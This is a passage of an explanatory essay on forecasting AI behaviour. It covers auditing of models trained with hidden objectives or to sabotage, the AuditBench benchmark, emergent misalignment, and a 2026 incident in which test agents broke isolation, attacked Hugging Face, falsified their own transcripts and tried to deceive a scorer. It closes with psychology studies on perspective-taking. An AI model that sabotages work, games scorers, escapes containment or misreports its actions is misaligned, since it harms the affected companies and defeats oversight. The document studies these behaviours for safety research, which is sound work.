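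Such a search fails when the auditor starts from a symptom. Searching for a recipe with misplaced chocolate only turns up more recipes, but the features active while the model writes the recipe include some about reward models. The researchers could also switch such features on and off to show that they helped cause the chocolate to appear. Researchers can therefore use the internal tools to connect a symptom to a cause, which a search cannot do, but the teams did not need this ability to win.

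The game is good evidence that auditors can find a written account of a model's objective among millions of other texts, but much weaker evidence that they could infer an objective nobody had written down.

### Three saboteurs and two benign models

The four teams knew that something was wrong with their model. In an ordinary audit, the model may be fine, and an investigator who always finds a problem will raise false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested for false alarms by mixing benign models with bad ones.

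Researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, while behaving mostly normally elsewhere. Two other versions were benign. An automated agent called Petri, which invents scenarios and plays them out with a model, produced about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits of new models, then had two hours to decide which of the five had been trained to sabotage.

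Bowman classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that the saboteurs were trying to sabotage the company at more than 97% and said he would try hard to block their broad release. He put the chance at less than 50% for the two benign models, but did not dismiss it because both behaved worse than the models Anthropic sells. In one transcript, a benign model acting as a monitor gave a clearly false report. He looked for further clear cases of sabotage by the benign models but could not substantiate any.

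These figures put a ceiling on his Brier score, the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes. The gap was less than 0.03 for each saboteur and less than 0.5 for each benign model, so

$$\text{Brier score} < \frac{3 \times 0.03^2 + 2 \times 0.5^2}{5} = \frac{0.5027}{5} \approx 0.10$$

Giving every model a 50% chance of being a saboteur would have scored 0.25. Someone who knew only that three of the five were saboteurs could have said 60% for each and scored 0.24. Almost all of the 0.10 upper bound on Bowman's score comes from the two benign models, where the bound is loose. His score was below 0.005 if he gave each of those two 10%, and about 0.08 if he gave each 45%.

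He discriminated perfectly, giving every saboteur a higher probability than every benign model. A random ranking would put the three saboteurs on top one time in ten, so luck is unlikely but can't be ruled out.

Five cases provide almost no evidence about calibration. If an auditor's verdicts at 97% confidence were right only 80% of the time, she would still get three out of three about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). To rule out a true rate below 97% at the conventional 5% level, she would need 99 correct verdicts in a row. An auditor who gets every verdict right also cannot appear overconfident, because her average confidence cannot exceed 100%.

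Testing more models of the same kind would not settle the question either, because the five models were closely related and one person judged them all. Even if he is well calibrated on sabotaging models like these, he might be badly calibrated on a model that misbehaves in a way he has never seen.

### Why the automated summary missed two of them

Petri gives each transcript a summary and a set of scores, then produces an overall report and average scores for each model. Only one of the three saboteurs stood out in the report and averages, the one whose training examples showed the most blatant sabotage. The other two also committed open sabotage at times, and in some transcripts they stated their intention. The summaries of individual transcripts almost always noted this, but the overall report left it out, and the two models' average scores were similar to those of the benign models.

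Rare events barely change an average. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts contain clear sabotage and score 10 for misbehaviour, while the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.08. In the actual audit, all five models also misbehaved in scattered, erratic ways, which made such small differences even harder to see. Bowman instead read the highest-scoring transcripts, where the rare cases are concentrated. He found many of these cases in transcripts that Petri had scored as bizarre.

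Treutlein and colleagues say that the automated agent would have succeeded alone if the benign models had behaved as well as the released version of Sonnet 4.5. That is plausible, but developers cannot count on benign models behaving that well, because a model may behave oddly and still be harmless. Both benign models scored clearly worse than the released version, so an auditor who used the released version as the standard would have suspected all five models.

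### Which tools help an investigator

One person's success with five models cannot show which methods work in general. To test this more widely, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing the regulation of AI or favouring a particular country, and does not readily disclose it. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, rather than a person, investigated the models. In each attempt, it questioned one model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

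| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the chat, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer begun for it, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
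| Adjusting internal activity to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

The three best techniques helped only when a second model supplied a large and varied set of prompts. When the agent wrote its own prompts, it did no better than with plain conversation. Tools that produced good evidence in separate tests often failed to improve the agent's results. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons: the agent used a tool too little, could not tell useful output from noise, or did not draw the right conclusion from the evidence it had. Team 4 had the same trouble with its sycophancy rating of 8.5.

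A new tool can also distract from a method that was already working. With the Petri summaries, the agent recognized models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 without them. But it recognized a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60.

How the researchers had planted the behaviour affected success at least as much as the tools did. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, the tools brought modest gains, which largely disappeared when the models had also received the more thorough of two kinds of training against confessing. Anthropic notes in its summary of the benchmark that tools for examining a model's internals helped mainly on the easier targets. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that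 had learned from documents and received the less thorough training against confessing.

These percentages overstate the agent's ability in some ways. Ten guesses is generous, since an auditor who has to advise for or against a release cannot submit a list and hope that one item is right. All 56 models have something hidden to find, so the test does not penalize an agent for suspecting every model. The agent also gave no probabilities for its guesses, so its calibration is unknown, as is that of the four teams.

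### Planted objectives and natural ones

An objective that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. In the 2025 game, documents in the training data stated the objective outright. They were also next to one another, so anyone who found one immediately had several. A natural objective would more likely come from many small influences scattered through the data, and there might be no text stating it that a search could find.

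The planted objective may also be harder to find than a natural one, because Marks and colleagues trained their model to hide it from investigators. Before that training, the model mentioned reward models in 23% of its answers when asked why it followed an odd convention in its programs. A natural objective might not be hidden this way. The two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either.

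How much a model reveals about a hidden objective can depend on how the model was built. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the 2025 model by giving the same objective to Llama 3.3 70B, a freely available model. They used the same documents but a different method for the later training. The original model revealed information about the flaws in 11.4% of samples when it continued a plain text about its own strange behaviour, and in 1.2% when it wrote the user's side of a conversation. For the rebuilt model, both rates were close to zero. The researchers found an internal feature that became active when the rebuilt model exploited a flaw, but no blind team has tested whether an auditor would notice it.

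If Team 3 had audited the rebuilt model, the hundreds of samples it collected might not have mentioned reward models. Three successes out of four is a result for one model, and another model with the same objective could have given a different result. It is therefore not an estimate of how often auditors find hidden objectives.

The sabotaging models of 2026 were easier to catch, partly because nobody had trained them to evade an audit. They also sabotaged some programming tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice. The audit was still not trivial, because two of the three models committed blatant sabotage in less than 1% of their responses to ordinary users' programming tasks.

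A model that sabotaged its work only slightly would be much harder to catch, because each flaw would look like an honest mistake. The auditor would have to compare average performance over many tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their automated agents do this effectively. A model that could tell it was being tested might also behave well until the audit was over.

Treutlein and colleagues conclude that their audit would detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company. A clean result is less reassuring the more often the audit misses such problems. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, says more generally that pre-release assessments can justify more trust in a model only if they reliably detect misalignment.

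Three saboteurs caught out of three is compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%, since an audit with that rate would still catch all three about 5% of the time. Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is a saboteur, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 37% of saboteurs, a clean result lowers the chance to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.63}{0.10 \times 0.63 + 0.90} \approx 6.5\%$$

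If it catches 97% of them, the chance falls to 0.3%. Both figures apply to saboteurs that do not hide, and this audit provides no detection rate for those that do.

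## Specialists faced with unexpected model behaviour

Somebody already knows the answer in an auditing game, but specialists usually have no known answer to check against when they forecast what a new kind of training will do to a model or explain why a model did something nobody wanted. In 2025, researchers collected forecasts about a strange experimental result before publishing it, and in 2026, two groups of specialists tried to explain a break-in by AI agents.

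### A result that experts did not expect

Betley and colleagues (2025) took language models that normally behave well and trained them further on code with security flaws. Afterwards, the models also behaved badly on questions that had nothing to do with code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models encouraged users to harm themselves, wrote that AI should enslave humans and made sexist remarks. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It was particularly strong in GPT-4o. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about his team's work, Owain Evans reports that it is even stronger in the newer GPT-4.1.

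Before publishing, the team asked researchers to judge several possible results, including the one it had found. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, their answers showed this result was highly unexpected.

Surveying people before they learn a result prevents hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable a known outcome was. Evans suggests that the training pushes a model towards malice in one area while nothing pushes it to stay well behaved elsewhere. Anyone who has heard this explanation may find the result almost obvious and sincerely believe that they would have predicted it. Including false results in the survey also helps. If it had described only the true one, respondents could have guessed that something like it had happened, because researchers rarely run surveys about experiments that found nothing.

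The wording of the options still affects the answers. A researcher who expected some bad behaviour outside programming might be surprised by praise for Nazis. Detailed outcomes are nearly always improbable, so a fair list of options describes the true and false results in similar detail.

### Surprise and calibration

A rating of surprise is not a probability. Suppose a researcher looks at a list of 20 possible results, knows that exactly one is true and gives each a 5% chance. Whichever it is, she will find it surprising. But she is perfectly calibrated, because one in 20 of her 5% predictions comes true. Her Brier score is

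$$\frac{0.95^2 + 19 \times 0.05^2}{20} = 0.0475$$

which is the best possible score for someone who gives all 20 results the same probability. A colleague who gave the true result one chance in a thousand would also call it very surprising, and he would have been far too sure that it was false. The rating does not distinguish between them.

Asking more experts about the same experiment would not help much in measuring their calibration. A hundred experts surprised by one result may all have relied on the same mistaken assumption about how training generalises, and there is still only one outcome to score. Researchers would need to collect probabilities for many experiments and compare them with how often the predictions came true.

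Experts' surprise ratings can indicate how well they distinguish true results from false ones. If they found the true result more surprising than most of the false ones, they ranked the options worse than a random ranking would on average. This comparison works only if the other results are false, and some of them may be true if they describe experiments that nobody has run.

It is also hard to say how often specialists are surprised, because researchers are more likely to survey their colleagues about a result that already looks strange to them than about an ordinary training experiment that went as everybody expected.

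Better tools might have made emergent misalignment less surprising. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the bad behaviour is broad but uneven across test questions. They could predict how well aligned a model's answer to a question would be after the narrow training from its internal activity while reading that question before the training. Some of the information needed for a forecast was therefore already in the model. But they were looking for a pattern in an effect they already knew about, and an expert reading a description of an experiment can't see the model's internal activity.

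### Two explanations of a break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent (a model that works through a task on a computer by itself) received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

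Two reports published on 26 August explained what the agents were trying to achieve. One is by OpenAI, and the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, is by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. Both reports infer the agents' motives from what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote while working.

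OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". It treats this as reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended. Fortune (2026) had already reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

Good evidence supports this reading. The agents thought that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks, and they took private files from a similar benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. OpenAI also reviewed the training of the research model behind most of the attack and found that cheating had increased. The vast majority of this cheating involved finding answers on public websites or in earlier versions of files. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward.

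Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked, and that stealing answers was secondary. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. They did not simply submit them, because they believed the scorer would check the record of their work and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, and the flags would have received full marks. But because the agents expected one, a flag was of little use to them unless they could also fool the scorer, and they hoped to learn how from records of other ExploitGym runs.

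The investigators also had AI agents classify the written reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Each attacker could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Attackers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
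| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts do little to distinguish the two explanations, because at least 86 of the 100 attackers must have had both of the first two reasons. A second classification, which assigned each attacker one main motive, is stronger evidence for the scorer explanation. It classified about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' attempts.

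If a quarter of the larger group actually belonged in the smaller one, the two groups would be the same size. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want another agent's record for the solution in it, or for clues about how the scorer had judged that solution. The 100 attackers were also reading one another's messages, so one persuasive message about the scorer could have given many of them the same reason.

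### How sure the investigators were

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent's plainly deceptive action was deceptive. The investigators did not notice the model lying, but are not confident they would have.

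The reasoning may also be a poor guide to motives. Readers in Levy and colleagues' experiment could barely tell which sentences of a model's reasoning had influenced later ones. In this case, the attackers often had no clear account of how the attack would help them and only hoped to find something useful. One agent summed up its position as "task impossible, peers doing it", which fits neither explanation well.

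Wijk and colleagues say that the attack "seemed" to be mainly about the scorer and that they understand it less well than simpler incidents. OpenAI states its explanation without such a qualification, although it also describes the agents' attempts to deceive the scorer. Neither report gives a probability that its account of the motives is correct. Nobody could yet check the accuracy of such a probability, because there is no independently known answer.

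### What would tell the motives apart

Both explanations describe agents trying to pass a test by cheating, but they lead to different predictions. An agent whose only goal is to get the answer should stop once it has the answer. The agents continued after working out how to produce the flags, which is strong evidence against the simplest version of OpenAI's explanation.

However, a solution can also mean a worked example of the intended attack, which would have satisfied even the strict scorer that the agents imagined. An agent with a flag therefore still had a reason to look for such an example, unless it knew the task was impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among these. An unsolved task is not necessarily impossible, but Wijk and colleagues report that many agents were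 already very confident that theirs was impossible. On this evidence, the scorer is the better explanation for most of the agents, though probably not for all.

Researchers could test this more directly by repeating the evaluation in a sealed copy of the environment and varying what they tell the agents. They would truthfully tell one group that the scorer checks only the flag, give another a worked solution to its task if one exists, and give a third neither. If the agents' main goal was to understand the scorer, the first group should stop trying to break out. If all three groups kept trying, habit or the example of other agents might matter more than either motive.

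The experiment would be hard to run on the right model. About 95% of the attackers were copies of the internal research model, which OpenAI has since shut down and locked away. The investigators could not question it. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, but it accounted for only about 5% of the attackers and might have had different reasons.

The existing records could help a little. Analysts could compare what the agents first searched for in the stolen material with what they did once they found it. The agents' final submissions for scoring would be the most useful evidence, but many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped suddenly on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents ended these runs, probably before the agents could decide how to cheat.

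Training records are another source of evidence. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to check whether misbehaviour can be traced to training runs that reinforced it. OpenAI has begun to do this and found that the research model had learned to look up answers, which supports the company's explanation. But the same review found that models had tried to deceive automated scorers. A model that had learned both habits could have acted on either one at Hugging Face.

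### Warning signs after the fact

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings before the break-in and failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

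That advice is the closest either report comes to a specialist's forecast made before the attack. It looks bad in hindsight, but judging it fairly requires knowing how many similar alerts were false alarms. If nearly all of them are, someone who always answers "no need to stop" will almost always be right, like a forecaster who never predicts a tornado, but will miss the one alert that matters. The people on call also gave no probability, so we can't tell whether they thought an attack was practically impossible or a small risk worth taking.

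Hindsight also makes it easier to pick out the right signal. When OpenAI later searched the training records, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed fairly flat, and only the more serious kind, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, had risen sharply. Someone watching the overall rate at the time would have seen little cause for alarm. OpenAI knew which kind to count because the break-in had already happened, and it says that hindsight improved its search.

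The warnings can also look more obvious together than they did to any one person. OpenAI writes that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the message board existed or how significant the communication between agents was. Other people at the company already knew some of what these leaders needed to know. This was a failure to pass on information, which is different from failing to draw the right conclusion from it.

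### Expertise and access

Outside investigators also had incomplete information. On their first visit to OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues worked with about 80 transcripts and then some 200 more, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. They were right to be cautious, because these transcripts turned out to contain only about 30% of the agents' activity related to the attack. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them a nearly complete set.

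The new material corrected some basic misunderstandings. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was an agent's name. They also learned that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. The same three people understood the incident much better with more data, which is consistent with access mattering at least as much as expertise. Their expertise probably helped them recognise what was missing and ask for it.

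None of this shows whether specialists predict AI systems better than other people do. Emergent misalignment surprised experts, but lay people might have been even more surprised, or might have expected a model trained to do one bad thing to do others. Experience with AI made no difference to how well lay users predicted a chatbot's choices, but this may not hold for specialists, because training a chatbot is very different from using one.

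A proper comparison would give specialists and lay people the same list of possible results before an experiment and ask both groups for probabilities. Developers could also ask staff before every large evaluation how likely agents are to break out of their test environment. Most runs would be uneventful, but over enough of them the company would learn whether breakouts given a 1% chance happened about one time in a hundred.

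## Imagining oneself in the machine's place

Someone who cannot inspect a chatbot can still try perspective-taking, which means predicting another mind by imagining oneself in its situation. In the experiments described here, people predicted other people, so applying the results to chatbots requires some inference.

### Simulation and theory

There are two classic accounts of how people predict minds. According to the simulation account, a person imagines being in someone else's circumstances, notices what she would decide and expects the other person to decide the same. To predict whether a friend will wait for a delayed train or take a taxi, she imagines standing on the platform with his luggage. She doesn't need to know how people make decisions, because she uses her own decision as the prediction. According to the theory account, she applies general beliefs about minds, for example that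 people who are late for something important will pay to get there. This can work even for someone quite unlike her, as long as her generalisations cover him.

Someone who predicts another mind's decision by imagining herself in its place will go wrong if she misjudges its circumstances, or if it decides differently than she would in the same circumstances. The second problem is more serious with chatbots. She can imagine being told to be a helpful assistant to a busy user, but she would still decide as someone who has had to earn money and dislikes losing it. Predicting from a theory of how the other mind behaves fails if the theory's generalisations are wrong, as when some students in the guessing game expected language models to play like calculating machines.

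Most people probably combine simulation and theory. Van Boven and colleagues suggest that people predict someone's emotional reaction by first estimating how they would react themselves, then adjusting for how the other person differs from them. The first step is simulation, while the second requires some theory of how the other differs, which many chatbot users lack.

### Starting from one's own view

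Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) propose in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* that when people imagine another person's perspective, they start from their own and adjust in small steps until they reach an answer that seems plausible. The first plausible answer they reach is the one closest to their own view, so they tend to adjust too little.

To test this, the researchers had 78 Harvard students read ambiguous e-mails from one man, with background that made clear whether he was being sincere or sarcastic. Half the students estimated what percentage of readers without the background would think he was sincere. The others gave the lowest and highest percentages they found plausible. When the background pointed to sincerity, the plausible range ran from 64% to 78% on average, and the average estimate was 78%. When it pointed to sarcasm, the range was 59% to 73%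 and the estimate was 61%. Both estimates were at or near the end of the range closest to what the students knew. When students had only three seconds to answer, the average estimate for sarcastic messages fell to 44%, well below the range.

People adjust further when they have a reason to. In another of the experiments, 61 Canadian students tasted Coke and Pepsi, knowing which was which, and estimated what percentage of uninformed tasters could tell them apart. The average estimate was 65%, but 54% among students who could win a $50 gift certificate for the best estimate. In an earlier test, half of the uninformed tasters had identified the drinks correctly.

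Epley and colleagues expect people to rely less on their own view when they predict members of radically different groups, because that view may seem irrelevant. A chatbot seems to fit this description, but He and colleagues found that people projected their own choices onto a chatbot about as strongly as onto other people.

### Twenty-five experiments

The students' first guesses in the cola experiment were nearly certain to be too high, so anything that lowered them also made them more accurate. The experiment therefore doesn't show that effort gives people insight into other minds. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) compares the students' task to predicting a two-headed coin. Someone who tends to call tails will do better if she calls it less often, even if she has learned nothing about the coin.

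The researchers therefore ran 25 experiments, mostly using tasks in which people's own views were not already known to mislead them. They also asked 336 people to predict the results for one of eight such tasks, and 68% expected perspective-taking to improve accuracy.

The first 15 experiments tested how well people read strangers. In Experiment 1, 57 students looked at photographs of 24 faces and judged whether each person was happy, sad, angry or afraid. The researchers told some of them to imagine themselves in each person's place and gave the others no such instruction. The perspective-takers spent longer on the task (102 seconds against 79) but got fewer faces right (17.9 against 19.1). Across all 15 experiments, perspective-taking lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

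Results varied a good deal between experiments. When people tried to tell real smiles from fake ones, perspective-takers averaged 12.2 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.7 for the others. When the experiment was repeated, perspective-takers did better, averaging 14.1 compared with 12.4. Both differences were statistically significant.

The next nine experiments involved couples, or strangers who had just talked to each other. In Experiment 17, people predicted how their partner would rate 37 activities, such as bowling and doing the dishes, on a seven-point scale. Perspective-takers were off by 1.33 points on average and the others by 1.13. Perspective-takers matched their partner's exact rating on 10.7 of the 37 activities but thought they had matched it on 24.4, compared with 12.2 and 21.4 for the others. In Experiment 16, with the same activities and slightly different instructions,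 perspective-takers did slightly better than the others, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

Perspective-taking had no consistent effect on confidence. It made people slightly less confident when judging strangers' faces, eyes and smiles, but made no reliable difference in the nine later experiments. Whether or not they had taken the other person's perspective, people slightly underestimated their scores in the earlier experiments and greatly overestimated them in the later ones.

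Eyal and colleagues think people were more confident in the second set because they knew more about the person they were predicting. The difficulty of the tasks may explain more of the overconfidence. Matching an exact rating on a seven-point scale is harder than picking one of four emotions, and Moore and Healy found that people tend to overestimate their performance on hard tasks. In Experiment 23, even people who had just met thought they had matched about 8 of 21 ratings, when they had matched between 3 and 4.

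Across all 25 experiments, the instruction to take the other person's perspective lowered accuracy slightly, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person given the instruction did worse than about 59% of those without it. People without the instruction were also trying to predict another mind, so the experiments show only that telling people to imagine themselves as the other person doesn't help, not that considering the other person is useless.

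The instruction did make people less egocentric in a test designed to measure this. A girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves, and her sister moves it to a red one. Participants estimated the chance that Vicki would look in the red container first, although she could not know the violin was there. In one experiment, the average estimate was 39% without the instruction and 28% with it. People can thus rely less on their own view without becoming more accurate. In the later experiments, the researchers also told some people to assume that the other person saw everything the way they themselves did, and this did not significantly reduce accuracy.

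### Imagining a partner's view or asking for it

The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the other would agree with 20 opinion statements. The couples had been together for ten years on average. Some predictors could use any strategy. Others spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. The rest spent five minutes asking their partner about half or all of the statements. They didn't use the scale in these conversations, so they still had to convert the answers into ratings.

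| Strategy | Average error (points) | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any strategy | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about the even-numbered statements | 1.15 | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asking about the odd-numbered statements | 1.21 | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asking about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

People who asked their partner about half of the statements were more accurate only on that half, so they learned specific answers but gained no general insight into their partner. The researchers had expected this, because the statements came from a set designed to be unrelated to one another.

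Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation between the number of statements people thought they had right and the number they did have right was only 0.15, which is not statistically significant. The data suggest that people who imagined their partner's day were less accurate than the first group and about as confident. Eyal and colleagues write that imagining the partner's day raised confidence, but the number of statements people thought they had right rose by 0.9, which could be due to chance, and confidence on a separate 0-to-10 scale was slightly lower than in the first group (7.05 against 7.30).

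All the groups were very overconfident, possibly in part because people counted near misses as correct. Each group had only about 20 couples, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

Asking also had an advantage because the researchers scored predictions against the partner's stated opinions, many of which the predictors had just heard. It may not have this advantage with a chatbot, because researchers usually score those predictions against the chatbot's behavior, which may differ from its answers about what it would do.

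### When one's own choice is good evidence

If imagining the other person doesn't help, relying on one's own view may be more reasonable than it seems. In four studies, Ross, Greene and House (*The "False Consensus Effect"*, 1977) found that people think their own responses are relatively common. Many psychologists considered this irrational because, if cooperators and defectors give different estimates of how common cooperation is, at least one group must be wrong.

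In 1989 Robyn Dawes argued that people can reason well and still be wrong in this way, because they have different evidence. Krueger and Clement (1994) explain the argument in *The Truly False Consensus Effect* with an urn of coloured chips. Someone who has drawn a blue chip should expect more blue chips in the urn than someone who has drawn nothing. A person's own choice is likewise a sample of one from the population.

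For the prisoner's dilemma, let $p$ be the share of people who cooperate, and suppose that a player considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she then finds that she would cooperate herself, Bayes' rule makes each value of $p$ more likely in proportion to $p$. Her new estimate is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p \cdot p\,dp}{\int_0^1 p\,dp} = \frac{1/3}{1/2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

By the same reasoning, a player who would defect should estimate 1/3. The two players' estimates differ by 33 percentage points, although neither has made a mistake.

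A person should rely less on her own choice when she knows what other people chose. If she has seen $n$ randomly chosen people decide, her own choice should change her estimate by $1/(n+3)$, which is about 4 percentage points after 20 people.

People seem to give their own choice more weight than this. In one of Krueger and Clement's experiments, participants' own answers still biased their estimates after they had seen 20 randomly chosen people all give the same answer. In another, 122 Brown University students agreed or disagreed with 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, such as one about liking to flirt, and estimated what percentage of adults would agree. For every statement, students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than students who disagreed.

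To find out how much of this was excessive, Krueger and Clement checked whether each student overestimated agreement more for statements she herself agreed with. Suppose that 70% of people like each of two actors and 30% like each of two others. A student who likes the first three and dislikes the fourth might estimate 80%, 80%, 80% and 20%. Her errors are +10, +10, +50 and −10 percentage points, so she overestimates the popularity of the actors she likes, and the correlation between her tastes and her errors is 0.66. If she had estimated 60%, 60%, 60% and 40%, the correlation would have been −0.17.

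The average correlation in the experiment was 0.16. It did not shrink significantly when the researchers warned students about the bias or showed them the true percentage after each estimate. These results are evidence of excessive projection, but the true percentages came from the questionnaire's manual and were meant to describe adults in general. A student who reasoned correctly about other students, then wrongly assumed that all adults resemble them, would also have shown a positive correlation.

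Projecting too little of one's own preferences onto others can also be a mistake. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Hoch in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences better if they had assumed that their spouses agreed with them.

### From people to a machine

Dawes's argument is about people predicting other people, and extending it to an AI system, as follows, is reasoning rather than an experimental finding. A person's own choice is evidence about what people choose, which is evidence about the system only to the extent that the system resembles people. The right weight for one's own choice is therefore its weight as evidence about people, multiplied by how closely the system resembles them.

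Suppose a player thinks there is a probability $L$ that a chatbot cooperates exactly as often as people do. Otherwise, its rate has nothing to do with people's and could be anything from 0% to 100%, so her best guess is 50%. If she would cooperate herself, she should predict a rate of

$$L \times \frac{2}{3} + (1-L) \times \frac{1}{2}$$

If she would defect, 1/3 replaces 2/3. The difference between the two predictions is $L/3$, which is the right weight for her own choice.

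| Likeness ($L$) | Cooperator predicts | Defector predicts | Difference | Difference after seeing 20 people choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 33.3 points | 4.3 points |
| 0.5 | 58.3% | 41.7% | 16.7 points | 2.2 points |
| 0.2 | 53.3% | 46.7% | 6.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

If she thought the chatbot tended to do the opposite of what people do, her own choice would be evidence that it would choose differently.

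Even a little direct evidence about the system makes a player's own choice nearly irrelevant to her prediction. Suppose the likeness is 0.5 and both players watch the chatbot cooperate in one game out of ten. By Bayes' rule, the cooperator should now predict about an 18% chance that it cooperates and the defector about 16%, which narrows the gap between them from 17 points to 2.

Neither player should be confident before seeing such evidence. A cooperator's 90% range for the chatbot's rate runs from 22% to 97% with a likeness of 1, and from 5% to 95% with a likeness of 0. Anyone who arrives at a narrow range by imagining herself in the chatbot's place is overprecise.

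In He and colleagues' model, any self-projection is a mistaken belief. But the 15-point difference between their cooperators and defectors would be reasonable for someone who knew nothing about other people's choices and thought the likeness was a little under 0.5. Most adults know something about how others behave, so the reasonable difference for them is smaller.

The comparison with predictions about people is more informative. If people reason this way, the ratio of the weight they give their own choice when predicting a chatbot to the weight they give it when predicting people shows how much like a person they assume the chatbot is. In He and colleagues' experiments that ratio was 0.87, which seems high for such an unfamiliar kind of mind, though participants may not have reasoned this way at all.

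### What an experiment with a chatbot would measure

Perspective-taking could work better or worse with chatbots than with people. It makes people less egocentric, which alone would improve their predictions of a chatbot that chooses very differently from them. But in earlier research that Eyal and colleagues review, people who imagined themselves as another person felt more similar to that person, and with a chatbot the similarity may be an illusion.

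To test whether imagining oneself as a chatbot helps people predict its choices, researchers could randomly assign participants to imagine being the chatbot, assume it would choose as they do, watch it make a few choices, or use any strategy they like. Everyone would then predict the same set of choices, including some where the chatbot behaves like people and some where it does not. Without both kinds, participants who merely projected their own preferences less would seem to have more insight. The best measure of insight would be whether a person's predictions rise and fall with the chatbot's actual choices across tasks. Participants would also have to give a probability or range with each prediction so that researchers could check their calibration.

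A study would need about 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Eyal and colleagues found. Most of their groups were much smaller, so they had to pool the results.

The researchers would also have to decide what participants should imagine when they put themselves in a chatbot's place. A participant could imagine being a person who has received the chatbot's instructions, and so use a human mind to simulate the chatbot. Or she could try to imagine being a system that companies trained on text and people's ratings, but she would then need a theory of what such training does. Researchers could assign each approach to a separate group to test whether either one improves predictions.

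## Asking a model what it would do

Someone who wants to predict what a chatbot will do can ask it. The chatbot's answer about itself is called a self-report. Asking worked well for the couples in the previous section, but a chatbot's self-report is useful only if it matches what the chatbot later does.

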